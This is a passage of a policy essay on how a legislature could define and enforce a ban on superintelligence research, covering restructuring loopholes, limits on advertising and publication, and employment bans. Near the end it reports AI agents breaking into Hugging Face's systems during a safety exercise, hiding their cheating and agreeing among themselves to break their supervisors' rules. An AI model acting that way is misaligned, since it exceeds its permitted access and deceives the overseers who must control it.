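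Suppose the fund's laboratory trains a model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into networks. The improvement triggers the presumption even though nobody wanted it. The government would have prescribed precautions, including filtering the training data and checking for general abilities that carry over into precursor skills. Skipping a precaution connected with the risk would be enough to prove recklessness unless the laboratory had evidence to the contrary. Extra precautions could help its defence, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence rather than manage it once it exists.

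For someone who wants a ban to work, this is the draft's best feature, because innocent intentions don't exempt a company. It also makes ordinary AI development legally risky, since programming and hacking skills overlap so much. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the burden of the precautions to be proportionate to the risk. The minister must also explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

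Some of the wording covers people nobody is worried about. A program that buys and sells shares without human direction can "independently obtain, control or direct financial assets", so High-Flyer might have committed an offence by improving its trading software, years before it founded DeepSeek. The dangerous technologies include vehicles capable of causing physical harm, which includes every car. The fund and the car maker could both reply that a skill counts only if getting better at it is reasonably regarded as a sign of approaching superintelligence. A court might well decide that good share trading is no such sign, but a fund would probably not want to risk a trial.

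The university laboratory would mostly fall outside the ban. A method that makes training cheaper doesn't improve any particular skill, and a model trained on eight chips is unlikely to hack anything important. A prosecutor could argue that the method facilitates superintelligence in general, though they could not rely on the presumption. But the laboratory could be guilty of automated AI research if it let AI agents plan and run even small experiments overnight.

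### Research topics

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts the research itself. Article VIII divides restricted research into a controlled class, which may continue under monitoring, and a prohibited class. Research can be restricted under the treaty because it advances AI towards superintelligence or because it would make the treaty harder to verify.

One unusual reason to forbid research is that it would make the treaty harder to verify. For example, a method for training one large model across hundreds of small sites, over ordinary internet connections, would let a developer stay under the treaty's chip limit at each site. The method might not make AI more capable, but it would make large training runs much harder for inspectors to find.

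A ban defined by topic would directly cover university laboratories. If a student finds a rule for updating weights that halves the computation needed to train a language model, the rule is just as useful to a covert project whether the student used eight chips or 10,000. The student's intentions and the capability of the test model don't matter either. Defining the ban by topic is the most natural way to cover the research that hardware controls miss.

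It is hard to know in advance what a piece of research will be used for. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on machine translation. A list of forbidden topics drawn up in 2016 would have had to include machine translation to stop them, and few people at the time would have seen why it should. The weather service has the same problem today, because a meteorologist who finds a cheaper way to train a forecasting network may also have found a cheaper way to train language models.

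A controlled class makes sense for the weather service. Its scientists could continue their work under supervision, and a reviewer could hold back the occasional method that would transfer to banned AI research. This requires reviewers who understand the work and decide quickly. In the draft treaty, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions may have to expand into other areas. That is probably unavoidable, because researchers will move to whatever the list leaves out, but it means scientists can't be sure a permitted field will stay permitted.

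The treaty sets separate thresholds for training, which cover some work that isn't research. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and monitoring, and larger runs are forbidden. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP at 40% of their top speed. The volunteers could train small models freely but would need permission for much bigger ones, even if they used only published methods.

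### How the definitions compare

In the table, "missed" means that a definition does not cover an organisation that the ban should cover. The model column uses the unconfirmed trigger of 10²⁵ operations, and the topic column leaves out the treaty's separate rules on chips and training runs.

| | Should be covered? | Size (SB 53) | Purpose | Model (US pause) | Capability (UK draft) | Topic (Article VIII) |
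|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games studio | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Weather service | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Perhaps wrongly caught |
| University laboratory | Yes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Mostly missed | Caught |
| Fund's AI laboratory | Yes | Missed at first | Caught while it admits its aim | Missed at first | Caught, perhaps with its trading software | Caught |
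| Volunteers | Yes | Missed | Caught only if they state the aim | Missed | Caught if their model gains a precursor skill | Caught |
| Company running existing models | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught only if its AI agents do AI research | Not caught |

The ban would not cover the games studio under any column of the table. Leaving companies like this alone is the main advantage of restricting organisations instead of hardware. The studio has about twenty times the computing capacity that the draft treaty's chip rules would allow without monitoring.

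Besides the pause, the American bill includes a ban on precursor characteristics. This ban could cover the fund's laboratory and the volunteers whatever the scale of their work, but it might also cover the customer-service company if the model the company runs can deceive people.

Only the topic approach covers all three organisations that it should. It is also the hardest to administer, because somebody has to classify research continuously, and a bad classification would harm ordinary science more than a bad threshold for large training runs. A legislature could reduce that harm by keeping the prohibited class narrow and putting doubtful work in the controlled class. It could also add a recklessness offence like ControlAI's for dangerous work that the classification missed. Size would still be useful for deciding who has to file reports. A laboratory of five people could reasonably be excused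 from paperwork, but there is much less reason to excuse it from the prohibition.

### Splitting, renaming and reclassifying

Any definition gives organisations a reason to restructure so that they fall outside it. The simplest way around a size test is to split. A developer with $900 million in revenue could become three companies with $300 million each, all below California's threshold. SB 53 prevents this by adding up the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone under the same controller. The three companies would still count as one if the same people controlled them.

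Control is harder to prove than ownership. American financial sanctions on a group of people extend to any company in which they together own half or more. Lawyers can apply this ownership test from a share register, but an owner can reduce their stake to 49% and keep running the company. A control test covers that owner, but it leads to arguments about who really makes the decisions.

A rule that covered only parent companies and their subsidiaries might treat the fund High-Flyer and the AI laboratory DeepSeek as unrelated, even though Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, controls both. A common-control rule would count the two companies' chips, money and staff together.

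Under ControlAI's draft, a person who directs, controls or materially influences work in the UK counts as doing that work. To judge this, courts may consider who approved the funding, who could start or stop the project, who allocated staff and computing power, and who set the technical goals. ControlAI wrote this list to settle which activities fall under British law, but it would work just as well for deciding whether a fund is responsible for its laboratory. A separate clause makes individuals liable if they are partly responsible for someone else's offence, which could include the partner who approved the laboratory's budget.

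Affiliate rules don't cover organisations that split the work but have no common owner. One company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and sell it to an unrelated company, which trains it with another 9 × 10²⁴. The finished model would have used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither company would have passed a trigger of 10²⁵ by itself. SB 53 deals with this by counting the original training plus any training a later developer adds. Any American trigger would need a similar clause.

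Research is even easier to divide. A large company could pay twenty universities to test one training idea each, then combine the results. No university would come near a size or model threshold, and each might not know what the others were doing. A topic rule would cover each university, and a funding test like ControlAI's could cover the company.

Renaming work helps a company evade a ban mainly when the ban depends on the work's purpose. A company can rename its superintelligence team an assistant-quality team without changing what anyone does. For the intentional offence, ControlAI rules out the likely excuses that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a sideline to other research. The recklessness offence doesn't depend on what the company calls the work, because the presumption of risk is based on what the resulting system can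 do.

A ban that allows no exception for good intentions would also cover some useful work. A security firm, for example, might train a system to break into its clients' networks to find and repair the weaknesses. On a plain reading, this work is designed to improve a precursor skill, so it would be banned even though it benefits the clients. A licence for defensive work would solve the firm's problem, but it would also give other organisations a reason to describe their hacking research as defensive.

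A laboratory could exploit a gap in the draft by reclassifying its work. For precursor skills, human involvement doesn't count if it is "nominal or perfunctory". The definition of automated AI research has no such exclusion, so work falls outside it as long as a person specifies or approves each material stage in advance. A laboratory could let AI systems run its entire research programme and pay an employee to click "approve" without reading the plans. Using the same wording in both definitions would largely fix this, although inspectors would still have to judge how closely an employee had reviewed the plans.

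Volunteer groups are the hardest to cover with an affiliate rule, because nobody owns or controls them. ControlAI's draft counts an unincorporated association as a person, so a prosecutor could charge the group, but a fine has little effect on a group with no assets. In practice, a ban would have to act on individual contributors and on whoever donates the computing power. The donor is probably the better place to start, because it is usually a company with an address and assets to lose.

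## Could advertising and publication be restricted?

Once a legislature has defined the research it forbids, it can also restrict how organisations advertise and publish that research. Advertising brings an organisation customers, staff and money, while published papers and code let others use its methods. American courts protect scientific publication much more strongly than advertising, so a US government would find a ban on advertising far easier to defend than a ban on publication.

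### What advertising does for an AI company

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence. The company announced on its website that it had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. By September it had raised $1 billion, with about ten employees and nothing to sell. Investors had little to judge it by except its stated aim and the founders' reputations.

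An advertising ban would have made the company choose another name and explain its aim only in private. Sutskever could probably still have raised the money, because investors already knew him. Unknown founders would find it harder to raise money, because they need strangers to hear about the project.

Established companies would lose less. Most people pay for an AI assistant because it drafts their letters or fixes their code, so a company that stopped mentioning superintelligence could keep most of its revenue and spend it on the same research. It would find it harder to recruit and raise money, because the aim of building superintelligence is part of what attracts staff and investors.

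### Advertisements for illegal work

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Courts usually judge restrictions by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utilities regulator had ordered electricity companies to stop promoting the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but in 1977 the regulator extended the order to save energy, and one company went to court. The test has four questions:

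1. Does the advertisement concern lawful activity, and is it free of deception? If not, the First Amendment doesn't protect it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in the restriction?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is it no broader than necessary?

The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that less advertising would mean less consumption. But the order also banned advertisements for electrical equipment that would save energy overall, so the Court found it broader than necessary and the company won.

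A law that banned advertisements for AI research but left the research legal would have to pass all four questions. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a substantial interest. The last question would be the difficult one, because a judge would ask why the government had banned the advertisements when it could have restricted the research. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Court struck down a law with this weakness, under which pharmacists could mix certain drugs to order without the usual approval as long as they didn't advertise them.

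If the research itself is illegal, the government can restrict advertisements for it without meeting any further test. That rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), a case about job advertisements. A newspaper printed vacancies under "Jobs—Male Interest" and "Jobs—Female Interest" and let employers pick the column. On one Sunday in January 1970, the same agency offered accountants $10,000 in the men's column and $6,000 in the women's. The city's commission ordered the newspaper to drop the headings because city law barred most employers from hiring by sex and barred anyone from helping them do it.

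The newspaper lost by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a city could obviously forbid a newspaper to print an advertisement for illegal drugs, and saw no difference in principle when the advertisement was for a job that illegally discriminated.

The American superintelligence bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligent systems. If Congress passed it, an advertisement for engineers to build one would propose an illegal transaction. If the bill included a clause on aiding the offence, like Pittsburgh's, prosecutors could also pursue the website that carried the advertisement.

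The website wouldn't have to investigate every employer. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that nothing in the Pittsburgh order stopped the newspaper from relying in good faith on what an advertiser said about a job. This makes the rule easy for the website to follow, but an employer can easily evade it by advertising banned research as work to improve an assistant.

The newspaper also remained free to publish advertisements criticising the law. An AI executive could buy a full-page advertisement arguing that superintelligence would cure cancer and that Congress should repeal the ban. The First Amendment would protect the advertisement even if it led many people to apply for jobs at the company.

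Advertisements for jobs abroad would be harder to restrict. In *Bigelow v. Virginia* (1975), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia editor who had printed an advertisement for abortions in New York, where they were legal. A laboratory in a country without a ban could similarly argue that the jobs it advertises are legal there, unless Congress had also forbidden Americans to take them.

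### What tobacco advertising bans achieved

In *Tobacco Advertising*, Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka estimated that a comprehensive set of bans on tobacco advertising reduces tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect. They compared 22 OECD countries between 1970 and 1992, according to *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*. Saffer's explanation, which the WHO (2017) quotes, is that a company that can't advertise in one or two media spends the money in the others.

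Later work partly contradicts the earlier findings on limited bans. In *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption*, Evan Blecher extended the comparison to 30 developing countries and found that bans reduced consumption there too. His study covered 52 countries from 1990 to 2005. According to *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation*, even limited bans reduced cigarette consumption.

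In 2025 Australian researchers pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants (Chadwick, 2025). They found that bans on tobacco advertising and promotion were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. If 25% of people would smoke without a ban, 20% lower odds would mean that about 21% smoke with one. The researchers found no clear effect on quitting. They thought comprehensive bans would probably have a larger effect, according to the BMJ Group (2025), which published the study.

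Other reviewers are less convinced that advertising bans reduce smoking. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* describes four earlier reviews, none of which found a clear reduction. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* (2012) found too little evidence to estimate an effect, and one Australian study it included found slightly more teenage smoking where bans were stronger. A paper on *youth smoking prevalence in developed and developing countries* reports that, of four early cross-country studies, two found modest effects and two found none. Countries that ban cigarette advertising often raise tobacco taxes in the same years, which makes the effects of the two policies hard to separate.

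On balance, comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising probably reduce smoking a little, and companies can at least partly get around limited bans. An American ban on AI advertising would be limited by the standards of the tobacco studies, because the advertising that Congress could clearly forbid is only a small part of how AI companies promote themselves. They rely largely on interviews, conference talks, essays and test scores, which cost them little and which the First Amendment mostly protects.

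The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because the AI research would itself be illegal, unlike cigarettes, which stayed legal when their advertisements disappeared. Few companies would openly recruit for a crime, even without a separate law against the advertisement, so an advertising ban would probably add fairly little to a ban on the research. It would mainly give prosecutors an offence they could prove from a web page.

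### How a published method spreads

A paper describes an idea and the experiments behind it, so other teams can avoid repeating the ones that failed. If the researchers also release their code, another team can run the method the same afternoon. Google's researchers published the Transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model. Without the paper, OpenAI would have had to hire someone who knew the design or invent it again. Barnett could trace the methods behind both an American and a Chinese model because researchers had published so many of them.

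Companies can also reveal useful information by announcing a result. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek published a comparable model, with its method, in January 2025. Knowing that the approach worked presumably helped DeepSeek. A rule covering only papers wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from revealing that it worked.

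The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bars member states from sharing prohibited research by publishing, teaching, supervising or hosting it. A lecturer who explained a forbidden training method to a class would break the rule as clearly as one who posted it online. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government acting within its own borders could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

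### How review before publication would work

Suppose the university laboratory with eight H100s wants to study a permitted topic close to a forbidden one. Scher describes two checks it might face. Before starting, it would register its research plan with the authorities, who would reject plans likely to produce forbidden results. It would later submit the finished paper to reviewers, who would decide whether the public could see it. Software could do the first screening in both cases.

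Registration mainly prevents accidents. It also limits the excuses available to a laboratory later found doing forbidden research, which could blame only a reviewer's mistake or its own failure to register. But nobody can reliably predict where research will lead, so the second check would still have to catch forbidden results that nobody expected. The draft treaty adds a secure channel for researchers to report accidental forbidden discoveries.

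Many computer scientists develop their code in public, where anyone can read it months before a paper appears. For work near the boundary, laboratories would have to keep the code private until reviewers had cleared it.

There are few enough AI papers for reviewers to read them all. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. At an hour each, about a dozen full-time reviewers could read those in a year, and covering the whole field might take several times as many reviewers. It would be much harder to find reviewers who can recognise a dangerous method in an unfamiliar subject, especially since the best candidates would be people whose research the ban had stopped.

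### American limits on censorship

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in the Pittsburgh case that officials could suppress speech before anyone has properly decided whether the Constitution protects it. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A research paper that halves the cost of training a language model might eventually do more harm, but the government would struggle to show a judge any direct and immediate damage from it.

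Review can be constitutional, however. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Court required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court to justify any refusal. A review system for AI papers would probably need a deadline of a few weeks and a judge with the clearance to read the papers.

The government has more freedom to restrict what people publish if they have agreed to submit their work for review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing to the agency but published a book without doing so. The government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him surrender his earnings from it. A legislature could similarly license controlled research and make review a condition of the licence. It couldn't easily extend that condition to an amateur who had never applied for one.

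### Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons and producing their fuel, except what the government chooses to release. This data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most official secrets become secret when an official classifies a document. A private citizen can therefore create Restricted Data without seeing a government file. The Act provides for fines and imprisonment.

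In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, tested the rule. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and factory visits. The government sued, and in March a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. While the magazine appealed, researchers for the defence pointed out that official reports containing details of the hydrogen bomb were on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a local newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

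The injunction delayed one article by about eight months. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court never had the chance to rule on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

The rule worked better on people inside the weapons programme, who had clearances and government salaries and kept a lot of engineering detail out of print for decades. But spies passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949. An American weapons laboratory later asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public literature, and by 1967 they had a credible design. These leaks mattered less than leaks of AI methods might, because anyone with a design still needed uranium or plutonium.

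The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a narrower power to impose secrecy orders on patent applicants, forbidding them to publish, disclose or even use their inventions. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents over the decades. In 1978 the government imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for an encryption device. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

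Secrecy orders catch inventors who want a patent. They miss anyone who simply publishes, which is what most AI researchers do.

### What happened with encryption

Cryptography is a closer comparison, because it consists of mathematics and of software that runs on ordinary computers. From 1954 the American government classed encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never shared a key to communicate secretly. The next year an employee of the National Security Agency, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that presenting such work at an international meeting might break the export rules. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman gave the talks himself so that his students wouldn't run the risk, and publication continued.

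In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the entire program as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers.

The controls did hold back commercial products. Until the late 1990s, American software companies mostly sold weakened encryption abroad, with keys so short that a French student broke one in eight days in 1995. The companies complied with a rule that hobbyists ignored because they had offices, customers and export licences to lose. An organisational ban depends on this difference between companies and hobbyists. But the weak products also cost the companies foreign sales, and they lobbied hard against the controls, as AI companies would under a ban that didn't apply to their foreign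 rivals.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, brought the main legal challenge. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to defend their decisions in court.

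*Bernstein* is weak support for the claim that the First Amendment protects all published code, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The appeal court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000 before the rehearing took place. The same year, another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but that judges may also consider what the code does when someone runs it. A paper that explains a training method would probably have the strongest protection, and working code somewhat less. It is much less clear whether a file of trained weights counts as speech at all.

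### The exemption for open research

American export law now largely exempts open science. A 1985 directive by President Reagan defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it made classification the only proper way to restrict such research for national security. The export regulations similarly exempt fundamental research. Without that exemption, a professor who taught a controlled technique to a foreign student in Boston could need a licence, because the law treats the lesson as an export to the student's country.

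A laboratory that intends to publish its results is usually exempt, but it can lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor decide what may be published. These rules have kept some unpublished industrial know-how from leaving the country, but by design they do not restrict published research.

A publication ban would reverse this logic by treating open publication as harmful. Congress would have to remove the banned topics from the exemption, and laboratories that accepted government review might also need export licences for related work. Universities would probably fight this harder than any other part of the ban.

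### How European law differs

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression in 46 countries, including the UK. It lets governments restrict expression by law where necessary in a democratic society, for reasons such as national security, public safety and preventing crime. Judges therefore focus mainly on whether a restriction is proportionate.

European governments have more freedom to restrict advertising. French courts fined a motoring magazine for publishing a photograph of the racing driver Michael Schumacher that showed a cigarette sponsor's logo. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the fine, although cigarettes were legal in France. A European state could probably ban the promotion of some AI research without first making the research a crime, and the ban could cover more than paid advertisements.

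Governments can also block publication in advance, but such restrictions are hard to maintain. In the 1980s the British government obtained orders that stopped newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the orders until the book appeared in the United States in July 1987, but not afterwards, because its contents were no longer secret. If only a few countries banned an AI method, publication on one foreign website could remove the justification for suppressing it anywhere else.

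A government can instead use export law to restrict publication, as Dutch officials did in 2012. They required Ron Fouchier, a virologist, to get an export licence before he published a paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. He applied under protest, received the licence and published. A court ruled in 2013 that the officials had been right to require the licence, but in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed one.

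National constitutions add their own rules. Germany's constitution protects scientific freedom without listing the usual permitted restrictions, so a German publication ban would have to rest on another constitutional value, such as the protection of life. British judges could declare an Act of Parliament banning publication incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they couldn't strike it down.

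### Would the ban mostly affect outsiders?

The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design and training data. A publication ban would change little for these companies and could let them keep their lead, because it would mostly affect universities, volunteers and companies like DeepSeek that publish their methods.

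This objection is right if publication is banned but the research stays legal. The ban would then protect the biggest companies from competition, and governments would know less about how far ahead those companies were. The objection is much weaker if the research is banned too, because a company can't use a lead in research it has had to stop.

A ban on publication could also discourage small experiments, such as those a university runs on eight chips. Inspectors have little chance of finding these experiments, but the researchers usually want to publish them. Secretive companies read those papers too, so a ban would cut off some of their ideas. Scher points out that if today's leading companies kept their methods from spreading, a covert project would have to learn from the open-source community, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

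Keeping those methods secret is difficult, however. Scher notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge that an employee can carry out in their head. Scher expects such secrecy to delay a covert project at first, but not to give lasting assurance that the project had stopped. A publication ban would also not affect methods already published.

### Losing sight of the research

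Papers name their authors and often describe their hardware, so outsiders can see who is working on what. A publication ban would hide this information as well as the methods, and inspectors would lose possible leads.

If a ban made companies nervous about describing their systems at all, voters would also have less evidence for deciding whether to keep it. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill, and that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Sanders could use those facts because investigators had published them.

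Supporters can reply that reviewers would see more than the public does now, since laboratories would have to submit plans and failed experiments that they never publish today. That would help the government but not voters, who would have to trust it. A narrower law could help both by restricting instructions for building more capable systems while expressly protecting reports of accidents, dangerous behaviour and what existing systems can do. Some reports would still hint at a method, as o1's release did, and reviewers would have to accept a few of those leaks to keep the public informed.

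The government could also publish figures about the review. It already releases a yearly count of secrecy orders on patents without revealing the inventions. For AI papers, it could report each year how many were held back, the average delay and the results of appeals. These figures would reveal no methods and would let outsiders notice if reviewers began to suppress ordinary science.

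## What would a ban on employment do?

An employment ban would stop organisations from paying people to do AI research, whereas a publication ban keeps results from spreading but leaves researchers in their jobs. An employment ban would slow research more if skilled people are harder to replace than chips or money.

### How many people matter?

Employers have paid the few people who are best at designing and training frontier models hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026). $100 million would buy about 3,200 H100 chips at about $31,000 each. A company that spends that much on one person presumably thinks good judgement about experiments is scarcer than chips, although it may be paying partly for what that person knows about a competitor's methods.

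For their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimated the size of the workforce from public counts:

| Group | Estimate | How they counted |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, and one executive's guess |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
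| Staff of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total employees at ten companies |
| People with basic AI skills | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI websites, students on a popular course, software developers |

The six contributor lists contain 2,708 names, from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Scher and colleagues rounded up to 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count. This gives a reasonable order of magnitude, but a contributor list can include people who tested the model or kept the servers running. The executive was David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. That is the opinion of one employer who could be selective.

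A government could keep track of the tens of thousands that Scher considers a reasonable overall figure, but not of tens of millions.

Barnett points out that if only a few hundred people are critical, a secret programme would also have trouble hiring them unnoticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A publication ban would stop everyone's papers, so investigators would have to look at where people worked instead.

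People with basic AI skills can become experts, but they do much of the learning in company jobs that involve large experiments. An employment ban would close most of those jobs, so fewer newcomers would become experts, though people already trained would keep their knowledge.

### Three ways to write the ban

A legislature could forbid organisations to pay anyone for restricted research. Contracts, job descriptions and payroll records would provide evidence, and prosecutors would deal with a limited number of employers. The ban would affect even a university laboratory with eight H100s, because its students need stipends and hope for jobs in the field. It would not cover unpaid volunteers or founders who live on their savings.

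A second option is to license researchers. British law does this for animal experiments, where the person, the project and the establishment each need a licence. A similar system for AI would give the government a register of people working near the forbidden topics, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose the right to work in the field. Deciding who needs a licence would be difficult. If everyone who trains a neural network needed one, the register might contain millions of people, including meteorologists. Requiring licences only for controlled research would keep it much shorter.

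The broadest version forbids individuals to assist banned research, whether or not anyone pays them. The draft treaty does this, and the help it forbids includes procuring and arranging collaborations. Scher and colleagues wanted the list to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. A broad assistance rule would also cover the volunteers. Without a limit, though, it could criminalise the electrician who wires the laboratory. One solution would be to make most people liable only if they gave technical help, and everyone else only if they knew the project's purpose.

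American courts would probably accept restrictions on paid work more readily than restrictions on publication. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required doctors to hold a licence, and judges have since generally given legislatures wide freedom to regulate occupations. A researcher could still argue that writing code or explaining an idea to a colleague is speech. That argument would be strongest against a ban on unpaid assistance, because the ban could apply to someone who did little more than have a conversation.

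### Americans in Chinese chip companies

In October 2022 the US government tried something close to an employment ban. It required "U.S. persons", which includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. According to the Federal Register notice, support includes shipping goods, helping others ship them, and servicing equipment. The rule covers items that American export law doesn't otherwise control, so an American engineer could need a licence to repair a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory.

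Similar rules on weapons had generally applied only to Americans who knew that their work contributed to a forbidden use. The government thought this was too weak for chips because Chinese policy mixes civilian and military work, and suppliers often can't tell which kind they are supplying. The new rule requires a licence even if the American cannot determine the final use. An AI ban would need a similar provision, since researchers rarely know how a training method will be used.

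Within a week of the rule, Gordon (2022) reported in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that it could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Evertiq, a trade news site, cites an estimate of 43 Americans in top posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Others held important technical jobs, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site.

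Companies reacted quickly. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a large maker of memory chips, asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, and the equipment maker Naura told its American staff in China to stop developing components and machinery, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. YMTC's chief executive, who held a US passport, had become deputy chairman before the announcement, according to TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*. The American suppliers KLA and Lam Research temporarily cut off YMTC, according to RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore.

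Other responses were less clear-cut. Shen reported in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that two American executives at Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) gave up their status as "core technical personnel" but remained employees. Their duties may have changed, or only their titles. Under an employment ban on AI research, it would be similarly hard to tell whether a company's best researcher had stopped doing research after moving to a post called "adviser".

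AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, kept his job and gave up his US citizenship to become a Chinese national again, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). The rule may have influenced him, though the company mentioned the change only to explain why he was selling shares to pay tax. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor* reports that the US government also softened its position and let some Americans keep working for Chinese chip companies.

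Chinese makers of chip equipment kept growing, with record revenues in 2025, and domestic machines' share passed 30% by one measure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. AMEC, one of these makers, now aims to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Lithography remains the hardest gap to close, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chip*.

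These figures don't measure the harm done by the loss of American staff, because the October 2022 controls also restricted equipment, which gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from local suppliers and probably raised those suppliers' revenues. The episode does show that companies will remove people from sensitive work within days, without waiting for a prosecution. It also suggests that a rule for one country's nationals does limited damage to an industry that can hire everyone else. An American ban on AI employment would have the same weakness against any foreign laboratory that could manage without Americans.

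### Help for foreign nuclear programmes

The United States has restricted nuclear assistance for much longer. Under a regulation called 10 CFR Part 810, Americans need authorisation from the Department of Energy before they help to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The regulation also covers technology for civilian reactors. The department has given general permission for most such work in a list of friendly countries, but work in China or Russia needs specific approval.

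In 2017 Allen Ho, an American engineer, pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this law and received a two-year prison sentence. He had recruited American specialists to advise a Chinese state-owned nuclear company. Recruiters are a sensible target because one recruiter can supply many experts and has to contact and pay them all. But prosecutors said the scheme began in 1997, almost twenty years before they charged him.

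Part 810 is a useful model for an assistance rule because it applies to advice as well as equipment, and its list of approved countries saves a lot of paperwork. It would need a big change for AI, however, because it exempts public information and the results of fundamental research, which a ban on AI research would have to cover. It also works alongside controls on nuclear materials.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

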